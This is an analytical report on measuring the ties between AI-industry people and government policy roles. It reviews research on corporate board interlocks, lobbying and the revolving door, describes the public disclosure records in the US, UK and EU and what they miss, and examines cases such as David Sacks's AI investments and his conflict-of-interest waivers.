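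Val Burris's 2005 study is a more direct test of political unity because it examines individual executives. He used the 1980 campaign contributions of 761 top executives. About 62% of them shared a board with at least one other executive in the sample. For each pair of executives, he compared the percentage of their donations that went to Republicans, so a pair who gave 90% and 60% differed by 30 points.

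The average difference was 34 points between executives in general and 24 points between those who served on the same board. Serving on the same board was associated with a larger increase in similarity than working in the same industry or state, which suggests that business interests and local politics don't explain the whole pattern. Executives on the same board still disagreed considerably, even though they met regularly.

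Burris's result has two limits that matter for AI policy. First, boards choose their members, so like-minded executives may have ended up on the same boards, and controls for industry and state do not rule this out. Comparing the candidates each executive supported before and after joining would be more convincing. Second, executives who support the same candidates are politically united, but they may still fail to get the policies they want.

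### Why the inner circle dissolved

The network that Useem and Burris studied no longer exists in the same form. Chu and Davis followed 27,192 directors of 2,454 companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and smaller US public companies, from 1997 to 2010. Directors with many seats create a disproportionate share of the ties between companies, because someone on *k* boards creates *k*(*k* − 1)/2 ties. Vernon Jordan, a lawyer and civil rights leader who sat on nine boards, created 36 ties, as many as 36 people with two seats each.

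| | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors on six or more S&P 1500 boards | 17 | 0 |
| Directors on exactly five | 44 | 11 |
| Average number of companies tied to each company | 7.14 | 4.98 |
| Average steps between two S&P 500 companies | 3.21 | 4.23 |

In 2000, Sara Lee's board was within three steps of more than 80% of S&P 500 boards. In 2010, the best-placed company, United Technologies, was within three steps of just over 60%.

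The main cause was that boards stopped preferring directors who already held several seats. In 1997, a director with three or more seats was 2.2 times as likely to gain another within a year as a director with one seat. By 2009, they were 0.66 times as likely. The change came abruptly between 2002 and 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when investors and the press began to see directors with many seats as overstretched. From 2004, the advisory firm Institutional Shareholder Services told shareholders to withhold votes from directors on more than six boards. Fewer than ten people exceeded that limit, so it was mainly a sign of the new attitude.

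Chu and Davis found evidence suggesting that boards' preferences had changed, rather than that busy directors had started to turn down offers. They looked at companies that had received shareholder proposals, which put their boards under scrutiny. In 1997 such companies tended to respond by hiring well-connected directors, but by 2009 they tended to avoid them. Smaller boards and new kinds of company in the index could not explain the decline.

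They also simulated the network twice. When boards' preferences changed as they had in reality, the average distance between S&P 1500 companies in 2010 was close to the actual 4.96 steps. When preferences stayed at their average for 1997 to 2002, the distance stayed close to its 1990s level of 4.16. So a modest change in boards' hiring habits, with no new law, was enough to break up a structure that had lasted a century.

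The effect of this change on political unity is less certain, because Chu and Davis had no new donation data. They gave each executive a simulated political leaning, moved it slightly toward the average of the executive's board colleagues, and adjusted the model until its results resembled Burris's findings. On the 1997 network, simulated executives who shared a board differed by 24 points and random pairs by 37. On the 2010 network, those who shared a board differed by 30, so the extra similarity between board colleagues had roughly halved. The model assumes that each tie had the same effect in both years. It shows how a sparser network would affect unity if Burris's pattern reflects influence, but it can't confirm that the pattern does.

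In a similar simulation of poison pills, 50% of companies had adopted them after 20 quarters on the 2010 network, compared with 62% on the 1982 network. The way the practice spread changed more. Halfway through, two-thirds of the companies adopting on the 1982 network had ties to three or more earlier adopters, compared with only a quarter on the 2010 network. A practice that still spread quickly in 2010 would have needed some means other than this network.

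Interlocks remained common, with nearly 85% of S&P 1500 companies sharing at least one director with another in the early 2010s, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Interlocking Directorates, Competition, and Innovation*. The share of companies with any tie can therefore stay high while the few people who held the network together disappear. A looser network also doesn't necessarily mean that business has less political power. Companies can still lobby separately, and earlier researchers thought that the dense network had made business politics more moderate.

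### Lobbyists and trade officials

Studies of lobbying start from a policy area instead of a list of companies. In *The Hollow Core* (1993), John Heinz, Edward Laumann, Robert Nelson and Robert Salisbury examined agriculture, energy, health and labour policy in Washington. They interviewed about 800 representatives of private interests, along with their clients and government officials. They asked the representatives which prominent people in their field they knew, then mapped the answers so that people with similar contacts appeared close together.

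In all four fields, the researchers found the middle of the network empty, although they had reason to expect a few well-known brokers there who could talk to every side and put deals together. Representatives mostly dealt with people who shared their interests. In labour, for example, unions and employers sat on opposite sides of the map with nobody prominent between them.

The interviews date from the early 1980s, when the inner circle of company directors was still intact, so the same country had a tightly connected corporate elite and a lobbying network without a centre at the same time. Which one a researcher finds depends on the rule for whom to include in the network. Power can be unevenly spread even in a network without a centre, because a group can dominate the narrow question it cares about without knowing anyone on the other side. A map of lobbyists also leaves out officials,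 who may do the brokering themselves.

Wendy Li studied US trade policy by reconstructing the careers of 658 trade negotiators who worked for the government between 2001 and 2020. She compared the order in which they held their jobs. More than half had passed through the revolving door at some point. Li found five distinct career patterns, which suggests that research limited to officials who leave for lobbying jobs misses much of the movement.

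She then built a network of the organisations that had employed these negotiators. Some business groups were well placed to exert influence, but they did not systematically bias the network and were absent from its inner circle. Business could become central only if its organisations acted together.

Treating every business group as a single organisation would make business look central in many networks, just as merging groups raises a Herfindahl index. Before merging them, a researcher needs evidence that they cooperate, such as joint letters or a shared lobbying campaign. Li found in earlier interviews that lobbyists shaped what trade officials took for granted. Industry may therefore not need a central position in a career network if its arguments reach officials by other routes.

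### Ties through the same investor

Most research on boards looks for one person who sits on two boards. Miles and colleagues also looked for investor-level ties, where two people from the same fund sit on the boards of competing companies. They used data from PitchBook, a firm that tracks investments, on 75,028 public and private companies with an office in North America. PitchBook also lists each company's competitors, which is more precise than treating all companies in an industry as rivals.

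| Companies in the data | Individual interlock | Investor-level tie | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 75,028 | 3.1% | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| The 21,294 with five or more known directors | 8.1% | 9.9% | 13.4% |

A search for individuals alone would have missed 1,118 (about 39%) of the 2,848 companies with a tie in the better-documented group. The rates were higher in some industries, at 16.9% in information technology and about 30% in pharmaceuticals and biotechnology.

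Missing data could explain the rise from 5.4% to 13.4%, as Miles and colleagues stress. PitchBook lists only 3.5 directors per company on average, while even small listed companies have about eight, so many ties must be missing from the data. But companies with well-documented boards probably also differ in other ways, such as being larger or having more outside investors, which could raise their true rate of interlocks. Applying 13.4% to all companies would therefore be a mistake. The method also counts two companies as competitors if either one lists the other, so a start-up that names Google as a rival is counted as Google's competitor.

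The data on investors make the ties look less accidental. In 44.8% of the individual interlocks, the shared director worked for an investor in at least one of the two companies, and in 36% for an investor in both. Where the dates were complete, the investor had usually put in money on or before the day its employee joined the board. In about a quarter of cases it invested later, after a median of 183 days.

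It is unsettled whether investor-level ties break the law. In 1994, the Justice Department won a consent decree against a machinists' union that had put two of its members on the boards of competing airlines, on the theory that the union itself held both seats. In 2003, a federal court accepted similar reasoning about an investment firm, provided that the directors acted as its agents. Miles and colleagues want courts to go further, but they acknowledge that some emerging industries may have too few experts for a strict ban to make sense. This version of the expertise argument could apply to AI.

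Their study measures ties between companies, so it can't show how often a fund connects a company to a government body. But it is a reason to record each person's employer as well as their board seats.

### Officials who join large companies

Studies of the revolving door are similarly hard to interpret. In *Leave the Door Open?* (2026), Eckstein, Granov and Shillo read the shareholder filings of every S&P 500 company and traced the careers of 6,430 directors and executives. They found that 495 of them (7.7%) were former officials, and that 298 of the 500 companies had at least one. They infer that most large companies value experience in government.

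The second number adds little to the first. The companies have about 13 leaders each. If former officials were scattered among them at random, the probability that a company had at least one would be

1 − 0.923¹³ ≈ 0.65

or roughly 320 companies out of 500. The observed 298 is slightly lower, so former officials are, if anything, a little more bunched together than chance would suggest. Companies may still prize them, but showing that would require comparing the 7.7% with the share of former officials among similarly qualified people whom companies could have hired.

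Eckstein and colleagues mainly argue that the revolving door is too varied for a single judgement. Of the 495 former officials, 83 came from the military, 65 from the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), two from the FTC and one from the Environmental Protection Agency. Over a third took up their current post within two years of leaving government. The average gap was 2.8 years for former members of Congress and 13.5 years for former Justice Department officials.

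Only 128 of the 495 had moved to a company in the sector they once regulated, the kind of move that worries critics most. That figure is probably too low. No S&P 500 company is classified under "politics" or "legal", so a former senator or attorney general could never count as a match, although both can affect every industry. The comparison also excluded former staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, because that agency oversees every company in the sample.

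Some of the other categories are loose too, since many of the people from the Federal Reserve had been directors of its regional banks, part-time positions that business people often hold alongside their main jobs. Those cases are closer to interlocks than to the revolving door. The survey also excludes moves into government and jobs at lobbying firms, law firms and private investment funds. It would have missed David Sacks's move from Craft Ventures to the White House, and it would also have missed a full-time return to the firm.

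Eckstein and colleagues conclude that rules on jobs after government should vary with the agency, the company and the position. Their data support the claim that patterns of movement differ, but don't cover what the 495 people did in office, so they can't tell which moves influenced a decision. They also want agencies to track where their former employees go, which would save researchers from having to read 500 company filings by hand.

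## Which records show who holds which roles, and what do they miss?

No government keeps a single register of who works for, advises or holds a stake in which AI company. Researchers have to fill in the table of people and organisations from records that exist for other purposes, such as policing lobbyists, informing shareholders and preventing conflicts of interest. These are the main ones in the United States:

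| Record | Who files | What it shows | How often | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying forms | Lobbying firms, and organisations with their own lobbyists | Clients, issues, lobbyists' names and past government posts | On registering, then every quarter | Free, from Congress |
| Proxy statement | Companies listed on the stock market | Directors, their recent jobs and their shares | Every year | Free, from the Securities and Exchange Commission |
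| OGE Form 278e | Senior officials | Outside posts, assets and income | On arrival, every year and on leaving | Office of Government Ethics (OGE) website, or the agency on request |
| OGE Form 450 | Other officials in sensitive jobs, and most special government employees | Outside posts and assets, without values | On appointment, then usually every year | Not public |
| Ethics waiver | The official's agency or the White House | The financial interest, and why the official may act anyway | When someone grants one | On request |
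| Advisory committee roster | The agency that runs the committee | Members and their affiliations | Every year | Free, from a government database |
| White House visitor log | The White House | Visitor, host and date | Only if the president chooses | White House website, in some administrations |
| Witness list | The committee of Congress | Witnesses and their affiliations | Every hearing | Free, from the committee |

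### Lobbying forms

A lobbying firm must register each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying, and an organisation with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on it. These thresholds have applied since January 2025. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate oversee the filings.

Registrants report every quarter which issues they lobbied on, which agencies and houses of Congress they approached, and who did the lobbying. They must also list certain government posts that each lobbyist held in the past 20 years, including seats in Congress, paid congressional staff jobs and senior agency jobs. They list these posts only when the lobbyist's name first appears, so a researcher who downloads just the latest quarter will miss most of them.

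Lobbyists don't list earlier private jobs, such as running a company, on their disclosure forms, according to training slides from the Public Affairs Council (2026). The forms would therefore show a move from a Senate office to a lobbying firm but not a move from OpenAI to the same firm.

The law's definition of a lobbyist also leaves out anyone who spends less than 20% of their time working for a client on lobbying over a three-month period. An employee who lobbies for seven hours of each 40-hour week (17.5%) can stay off the forms.

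Some filers leave out posts that they should list. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an annual review by Congress's audit agency, checked a random sample of 101 quarterly reports and estimated that about 22% of all reports may not have properly disclosed lobbyists' past government posts, with a margin of error of up to nine percentage points. One report can name many lobbyists, so the share of lobbyists with a missing post could be quite different. GAO also doesn't look for lobbyists who never registered.

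### Counting moves out of Congress

LegiStorm, a company that sells data on Congress and its staff, tracks moves between Congress and lobbying. It counted 866 members and staff who moved to lobbying or related private jobs in 2025, 60% more than in 2024 and above the previous record of 777 in 2007. It also counted 125 lobbyists who moved into Congress, up from 77.

These are counts, and they don't show whether people leaving Congress have become more likely to go into lobbying. That depends on how many people left each year, which LegiStorm doesn't report. Suppose 4,000 people left in 2025 and 3,000 in 2007. The share who went into lobbying would then have fallen from 26% to 22%, even though the number who did so in 2025 was a record. The ranking of individual offices has the same problem. Senator Chuck Schumer's office has the most former staff on LegiStorm's list, with 113, but he is a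 party leader who has been in the Senate since 1999 and has employed more people than most senators.

Comparing 2025 with 2024 also exaggerates the trend, because fewer people make these moves in presidential election years and more do in the year after. The totals can change as late reports arrive. LegiStorm reports a 59.74% rise in moves into Congress, which fits 123 moves rather than 125, so the count may have changed while the company was writing it up.

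### Company filings

Listed companies send shareholders a proxy statement before each annual meeting. It gives every director's main jobs and other listed-company board seats over the past five years. It is the simplest way to check a cell like the one for Marc Andreessen's seat at Meta, which affected the density of the five-person PCAST network.

Most start-ups and venture capital firms aren't listed, so they don't publish proxy statements. A private company that raises money often has to file a short notice called Form D, which names its executives and directors. Once the fundraising is over, the company doesn't have to report changes to its board. Researchers therefore rely on commercial databases such as PitchBook, though PitchBook's lists of directors have gaps.

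### Policy staff who aren't lobbyists

Many people who work on policy for companies never appear on a lobbying form. In *Investing in Political Expertise*, Hall and Sun (2026) estimated how many, using LinkedIn profiles of about 100 million workers collected by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. They searched for job titles with terms such as "public policy" and "regulatory affairs". They then had a language model read more than 40,000 job postings to judge which titles were policy jobs, and weighted each title accordingly. When they read 500 of the postings themselves, they agreed with the model on 95.8%.

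They estimated that the companies had 258,722 policy staff, or 167,417 without regulatory compliance staff. The same companies had 12,923 lobbyists. That is 20 policy workers for each lobbyist, or 13 without compliance staff. Nearly 70% of the lobbyists had worked in government, compared with 1.76% of the policy staff.

A network built from lobbying forms would therefore consist largely of former officials and make the revolving door look more important to corporate politics than it is. The forms miss less at some of the largest technology companies. Meta averaged about 126 policy staff and 64 lobbyists, and Amazon 77 and 43, or roughly two policy workers per lobbyist at each company.

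Hall and Sun argue that policy staff escape disclosure because they generally don't speak to government officials, but their analysis of job postings makes this less clear. They classified 16% of the postings as advocacy with policymakers, 42% as compliance, 15% as research, and 20% as not policy jobs. If one in ten of the 167,417 policy staff contacted officials, that tenth would outnumber registered lobbyists. The study doesn't observe how policy staff spend their time, so it can't show how many contact officials.

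### Professional profiles

LinkedIn profiles cover private jobs that no official form records, and they are easy to collect in bulk, but their owners can rewrite them at any time. *Time Travel on Professional Profiles* (Bloom, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly versions of Revelio's data to see what people changed between August 2020 and January 2026.

The sample covered 29.4 million established US profiles, which already existed in September 2022 and had at least 100 connections. An edit counted if it changed the title or description of a job the person had left at least 60 days earlier, when the work itself could no longer have changed. About 19.7% of users had made at least one such edit, and the median edit came more than four years after the person left the job.

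These edits are especially common among the people a study of AI policy would include. The rate was nearly one in three in technology and information, and 57% among people in AI leadership roles. It was nearly three times as high for users with more than 500 connections as for those with 100 to 200. Researchers often keep only well-connected profiles to weed out fake ones, which makes this problem worse.

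People also edit old job descriptions to follow fashion. Job descriptions as they stood in 2026 showed around 30% more people in AI-related jobs in 2022 than the same profiles had shown at the time. Counting "AI policy" posts from today's profiles would therefore probably make an AI network appear to have formed earlier than it did. Bloom and colleagues measured changes to titles and descriptions, which are less trustworthy than the record of who worked for which employer because editing them doesn't by itself change that record. Hall and Sun rely on job titles, so their estimates of how fast policy teams grew may be more affected by these edits than a list of employers would be.

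### Financial holdings

Senior US officials report their assets on OGE Form 278e, which the public can read. *Interests in property*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires them to list every investment worth more than $1,000, but they give a range of values instead of an exact amount.

The Office of Government Ethics' *OGE Form 278e* guide illustrates this with an invented venture capital fund, Crocus Partners II, that holds stakes in three companies. The official's shares of two of them are worth $15,001 to $50,000 each, and the share of the third is worth $1,001 to $15,000, so the total could be anywhere from $31,003 to $115,000. The ranges get wider as the amounts rise, and the highest is "over $50,000,000", so an official with $60 million in a company and one with $6 billion would report the same range.

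Value ranges make a tie hard to weight, but funds can hide it completely. Officials normally have to list each company that a fund owns, but not if the fund is an "excepted investment fund". Such a fund must have many investors, be outside the official's control, and be either publicly available or widely diversified. An official with a stake in one may have an indirect stake in an AI company that doesn't appear on the form.

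A column on the form marks each entry as "yes" (an excepted fund), "no" (a fund that isn't excepted) or "N/A" (not a fund). In 2023 the ethics office considered dropping "N/A". The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2023) opposed this because it would make the reports harder to understand. A "no" could then mean either a company or a fund whose investments the official should have listed.

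Venture capitalists usually have to list the companies in their own funds, because their funds rarely qualify for the exception. But partners often earn most from carried interest, a share of the fund's profits. The guide lets officials describe it as, for example, 20% of profits above a 6% return, with "value not readily ascertainable". Disclosures may therefore omit the dollar value of an investor's largest financial interest in AI companies.

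Officials also describe a private company's line of business in their own words, which makes AI holdings hard to find. Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work* summarised a New York Times investigation of Sacks's disclosures, which found 438 investments listed as software or hardware in companies that presented themselves as AI businesses. A search for "artificial intelligence" would miss them. But counting all 438 as AI companies could overstate his stake in AI policy, since many software firms now advertise an AI feature. A researcher could report totals with and without these companies, or check what each one sells.

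Most special government employees file the confidential Form 450 instead. The Office of Government Ethics' *OGE Form 450* instructions describe its purpose as avoiding real or apparent conflicts of interest. Agency ethics staff use it to decide which matters an official should stay out of, but outsiders can't check their decisions. A network study based on public forms will therefore tend to miss the financial ties of part-time advisers, the officials most likely to keep an outside job. Agencies also don't routinely publish how many days these advisers work, so Senator Warren had to ask Sacks.

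Ethics waivers fill part of this gap. A federal criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars officials from taking part in matters that affect their financial interests. An agency can waive the ban if it decides the interest is too small to affect the official's work or, for advisory committee members, if the need for their services outweighs the conflict. Anyone can request a copy of a waiver, and the White House posted Sacks's waiver of 5 March 2025 on its website.

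A waiver describes interests that a confidential form would keep private, and it gives the date from which the official was free to act. Its reasoning may be less useful. Kathleen Clark told Michigan Public that Sacks's waivers lacked "rigorous objective ethics analysis". A waiver is therefore good evidence that a financial tie existed, but weak evidence that the tie was harmless.

### Who gets a hearing

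Some ties involve access but no job or money. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires federal advisory committees to disclose their members, and a General Services Administration database lists them with their affiliations, including the members of PCAST. The law exempts committees made up entirely of regular federal employees, which should include the White House AI task force. The public can therefore look up the people who advise on AI policy more easily than the officials who decide it.

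Visitor logs would be more revealing, but the president decides whether to publish them. The Obama and Biden administrations published many White House visits, while Trump stopped doing so in 2017. A federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that the public can't get records of visits to the president's office under freedom of information law. But researchers can request the calendars of officials at most agencies, including the Office of the US Trade Representative.

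Hearing witness lists are public, and committees usually also publish recordings and written testimony. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) uses these records to study six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but the final hearing, on insiders' perspectives, included former staff who had become critics of AI companies, such as William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI. Coding witnesses by their most famous employer would group him with the executives he criticised. The lists also leave out private meetings, such as the nine closed "insight forums" on AI that Schumer hosted in 2023, although his office published the attendees' names.

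### Records in the UK and the EU

| Type of tie | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Register of consultant lobbyists, updated every quarter | Transparency Register, updated every year |
| Board seats | Companies House, for all companies, updated within 14 days of a change | Separate national company registers |
| Holdings | Published lists of ministers' and MPs' interests | Declarations by commissioners and members of the European Parliament |
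| Access | Ministers' and top officials' meetings, published every quarter | Meetings of commissioners and senior staff with lobbyists, published online |
| Jobs after office | Advice from the Civil Service Commission or the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards | Commission decisions on former commissioners' jobs |

The UK lobbying register is much narrower than the American one. It covers only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants for paying clients, so an AI company's own lobbyists don't appear. The EU register does cover companies' own lobbyists, but each entry gives only the number of people, a range for spending, and the names of a few individuals. Since 2025 the European Commission has published all its managers' meetings with lobbyists. Before that, only top officials had to disclose theirs.

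The UK has better records of company directors. Companies House lists the directors of private as well as listed companies, and gives each director's month and year of birth, which helps distinguish people with the same name. In October 2025, the government closed the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which had reviewed new jobs for former ministers and senior officials, and split its work between the two bodies in the table.

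### Turning names into ties

To build a network, a researcher has to decide whether names in two records refer to the same person. Strict rules miss people who use a nickname or a married name, but loose rules can treat different people as one. Hall and Sun matched 23.5 million LinkedIn users to voter files to find their party registration. They first required the full name, a similar birth year and a home within five miles of the person's workplace. They then relaxed each condition in turn, until they allowed a match anywhere in the state and on only the first four letters of the first and last names.

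At that point, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would have the same name as a Jackson Clarkson. Hall and Sun reduced the risk by dropping anyone who matched several voters, and they matched only about 36% of users. This method may be acceptable for estimating the politics of a large workforce, where many errors cancel out. In a network of 50 AI officials, one wrong match could falsely connect a company to a ministry, so someone should check each match by hand against a second fact, such as an employer, a middle name or a university.

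Language models can now also extract ties from text. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* collected about 13,000 documents by searching the web for news about 36 AI model developers. A model read each document twice and listed every relationship it found, with the two names, the type of tie and the supporting passage. The researchers then checked 50 randomly chosen relationships against their sources. They confirmed 45 in full, could not check four, and found one that the model had labelled as proposed when it was already established.

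That is one error in 46 checkable relationships, or about 2%. With a sample this small, the true error rate could be as high as about 11%. The check also misses ties that the model overlooked or that weren't on any English-language page the search could reach. Researchers also have to decide whether to merge names such as Google, DeepMind and Alphabet, which may refer to the same organisation.

The team removed organisations that appeared in fewer than three relationships, partly to filter out the model's hallucinations. The same rule would be risky for a personnel network, because an important adviser may appear only in one announcement. The team also left individuals out of most of its analysis, so anyone studying personnel would need the full dataset.

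### Why one wrong tie can matter

Errors like these affect some measures much more than others. For example, a network might have five people, with a tie between any two who have worked together. Ana and Ben work on policy at an AI company. Ben used to work with Clara, who is now a lobbyist. Clara once worked in a Senate office with Dan, who is now at an agency with Eva. The true network is a chain, Ana–Ben–Clara–Dan–Eva.

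Suppose Clara's lobbying form leaves out her Senate job, so the researcher misses her tie to Dan. Or suppose the researcher confuses Ana with someone with the same name who once worked with Eva, and records a tie that doesn't exist.

| Network | Density | Ana | Ben | Clara | Dan | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Clara–Dan tie missing | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
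| False Ana–Eva tie added | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The columns with names show each person's betweenness. Each error changes density by 0.1, but the missing tie takes Clara from the most important broker to no broker, because it leaves no path between the company and the agency. The false tie turns the chain into a ring in which everyone has the same betweenness.

The contrast is greater in larger networks. Suppose a single tie connects two groups of 50 people, and everyone knows everyone else in their own group. Each of the two people who form that tie has a betweenness of 49 × 50 = 2,450. If the records miss the tie, both scores fall to zero, while density drops only from 0.4952 to 0.4949. Missing a tie inside either group would barely change either measure. Missing records therefore distort betweenness most for brokers between industry and government, who are often the people of most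 interest.

Researchers can test how fragile a result is by deleting a random tenth of the ties, adding a few false ones, recalculating, and repeating this many times. If the same person ranks first nearly every time, random errors probably don't explain the ranking. But real gaps tend to affect whole groups, such as company policy staff and advisers who file Form 450, so it also makes sense to add plausible ties for one missing group at a time and see whether the same brokers still stand out.

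## How concentrated are the investor and executive ties around AI policy?

Public records and press reports have gaps, but they are enough to establish who held the most prominent AI posts in the United States, Britain and France, and which companies or funds those people came from or joined later. The table lists 13 cases. Because all of them are well known, they can't show how common each kind of tie is.

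| Person | Government role | Industry or investor tie | Both at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt | Chair, National Security Commission on AI, 2018–21 | Director of Google's parent company, Alphabet, until 2019; founder of a venture capital firm | Yes |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US AI Safety Institute, 2024–25 | Anthropic, from 2025 | No |
| Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council, 2021–25 | Anthropic, from 2025 | No |
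| David Sacks | White House AI and crypto adviser, 2025–26 | Co-founder of Craft Ventures | Yes |
| Sriram Krishnan | White House AI adviser, 2025–26 | General partner at Andreessen Horowitz until late 2024 | No |
| Michael Kratsios | Director of the White House science office, from 2025 | Thiel Capital, then Scale AI | No |
| Jacob Helberg | Under secretary of state, from 2025 | Adviser to the chief executive of Palantir | No |
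| Dean Ball | White House science office, April to August 2025 | Think tanks before and after | No |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the UK's AI taskforce, later its AI Safety Institute, from 2023 | Investor in AI start-ups | Yes |
| Matt Clifford | UK prime minister's AI adviser, 2025 | Co-founder of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First | Yes |
| Rishi Sunak | UK prime minister, 2022–24 | Adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, from 2025 | No |
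| George Osborne | UK chancellor, 2010–16 | OpenAI, from December 2025 | No |
| Cédric O | French digital minister, 2019–22; government AI committee, 2023 | Adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, from 2023 | Yes, while on the committee |

Five of the 13 had a government role and an industry tie at the same time, all in part-time or temporary posts. Full-time officials usually have to give up outside jobs first, so their ties appear as revolving-door moves. The number of interlocks in AI policy may therefore depend as much on how often a government uses part-time advisers as on which party is in power.

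### The United States

Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. Schmidt, who had run Google for a decade, chaired it until it closed in 2021. Four of the other 14 commissioners worked for large cloud computing companies: Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Counting Schmidt, a third of the members came from four companies. By comparison, eight of PCAST's 13 members in 2026, including Catz, came from companies that fund AI, build it or supply its equipment and computing. The Revolving Door Project's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026) counts 12 because it includes every executive or venture capitalist with significant AI investments.

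The best-known ties of Biden's officials formed after they left office. Kelly ran the AI Safety Institute when it signed agreements in August 2024 to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and she joined Anthropic the next year. If the hope of a job had influenced her, the institute should have gone easier on Anthropic than on OpenAI before she left, but the dates alone don't show whether it did.

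Under Trump, the main movement has been from industry into government. The Revolving Door Project links Kratsios to the investor Peter Thiel, for whom he was chief of staff at Thiel Capital. Its profile of him leaves out Scale AI, the data-labelling company where he worked between Trump's two terms. Scale supplied Google and OpenAI, and Axios (2025) reported that Meta agreed in June 2025 to pay about $15 billion for 49% of the company. Whether that deal gave Kratsios a conflict of interest depends on whether he still held Scale shares, which his job history can't show.

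Helberg had advised the chief executive of Palantir, a data company that Thiel co-founded. Ball, who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, is the exception. He worked at think tanks just before and after his four months in the White House, so finding an industry tie would mean looking at who funds those think tanks.

These five Trump officials each came from a different employer, so the Herfindahl index by last employer is 5 × (1/5)² = 0.2, the lowest value possible for five people. But Sacks worked with Thiel at PayPal, Kratsios worked for Thiel's fund, and Helberg advised a company Thiel co-founded. Putting those three in one group raises the index to (3² + 1² + 1²)/5² = 0.44. A critic could object that anyone who looks at five careers in the same industry will find some link between three of them.

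Andreessen Horowitz has several ties of its own. Scott Kupor, its managing partner, became head of the federal government's personnel agency in July 2025, and Marc Andreessen sits on PCAST. The Revolving Door Project also notes that Andreessen said in December 2024 that he was spending half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, helping to choose staff.

That statement complicates the selection account, under which officials get posts because of views they already hold. If an investor helps choose the officials, he can influence policy without asking them for anything. To detect this, a researcher would need to know whom Andreessen recommended and who else was considered, and neither appears in the usual records.

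### Britain and France

British governments of both main parties have put investors in charge of AI work. Sunak, a Conservative, made Hogarth chair of a new AI taskforce in June 2023, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. Two months before his appointment, Hogarth had published an essay calling on companies to slow the race toward AI that surpasses people. Clifford helped Sunak prepare the 2023 AI Safety Summit and later wrote an action plan for Keir Starmer's Labour government that focused on building computing capacity and spreading the use of AI.

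Hogarth, Clifford and Sacks all invested in AI start-ups while advising a government, so a simple count would group them together. But their views differed a great deal, and Hogarth's essay shows that he held his before he took the post. An investor tie alone is therefore a poor guide to whether someone wants strict or light regulation.

The two British politicians who later joined AI companies also differ. Sunak, who founded the institute that tests such companies' models, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic 15 months after leaving office. Osborne joined OpenAI more than nine years after leaving the Treasury, and he had left more than six years before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI may value his contacts, but he can't have made his decisions as chancellor to earn a job there. A count of former ministers at AI companies should record how long ago they left office and whether they dealt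 with AI while in it.

In France, O left the government in May 2022 and took up his role at Mistral after it started in 2023. That September, the prime minister put him and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, on a committee advising on generative AI, giving the new start-up two seats. O's case was first a revolving-door move and then an interlock.

### How many AI investments did Sacks have?

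The Sacks case has the most detailed public record. *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (The New York Times, 30 November 2025) counted 708 technology investments in Sacks's financial filings, held directly or through Craft. At least 449 were in companies with ties to AI, and another 20 were in crypto.

The AI figure depends on what counts as an AI company:

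| Rule for counting | Investments | Share of the 708 |
|---|---|---|
| His ethics waiver lists the company under "A.I. Interests" | 11 | 1.6% |
| The company has "AI" in its name | 41 | 5.8% |
| The waiver lists it under AI, or the company promotes itself as an AI business, offers AI services or has "AI" in its name | 449 | 63.4% |

The waiver put Palantir under "software as a service", although the company advertises AI-powered automation. The White House said that many of the software companies did not yet use AI materially in their core business, though many probably would. The narrow count of 11 is probably closer to the relevant number for a rule that applies only to developers of the largest models, and perhaps still too high, while the broad count of 449 is closer for a policy meant to speed up the use of AI everywhere.

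A count of companies also doesn't measure the money involved. The filings omit the value of the remaining AI and crypto stakes. Craft's funds hold many of these stakes, so part of any gain would go to the funds' other investors.

### The two waivers

Sacks sold many of his assets before and after he started. He and Craft disposed of more than $200 million in crypto assets, at least $85 million of it his own, according to *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). The White House gave him two conflict-of-interest waivers to cover his remaining holdings.

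White House counsel David Warrington signed the crypto waiver on 5 March 2025. The Lever quoted the waiver as covering "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry. That phrase means rules for a whole industry rather than a contract or an investigation involving one company.

The waiver's rationale was that Sacks's remaining crypto interests were too small to affect his integrity. They made up less than 3.8% of his investment assets, according to a May 2025 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren on the Senate Banking Committee's website. A percentage is a lenient test for a very rich person. Michigan Public described Sacks as a billionaire, and 3.8% of $1 billion is $38 million. Warren pointed out that the public couldn't check the 3.8% figure because his full disclosure form was not public.

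The AI waiver came out later. The New York Times dates both waivers to March, but Axios reported that the White House posted the AI waiver online on 13 June. If both are right, at least ten weeks passed before the public could read it. During that time Sacks negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American AI chips, most of them from Nvidia, to the United Arab Emirates. People could cite the waiver to object to his role in that deal only afterwards.

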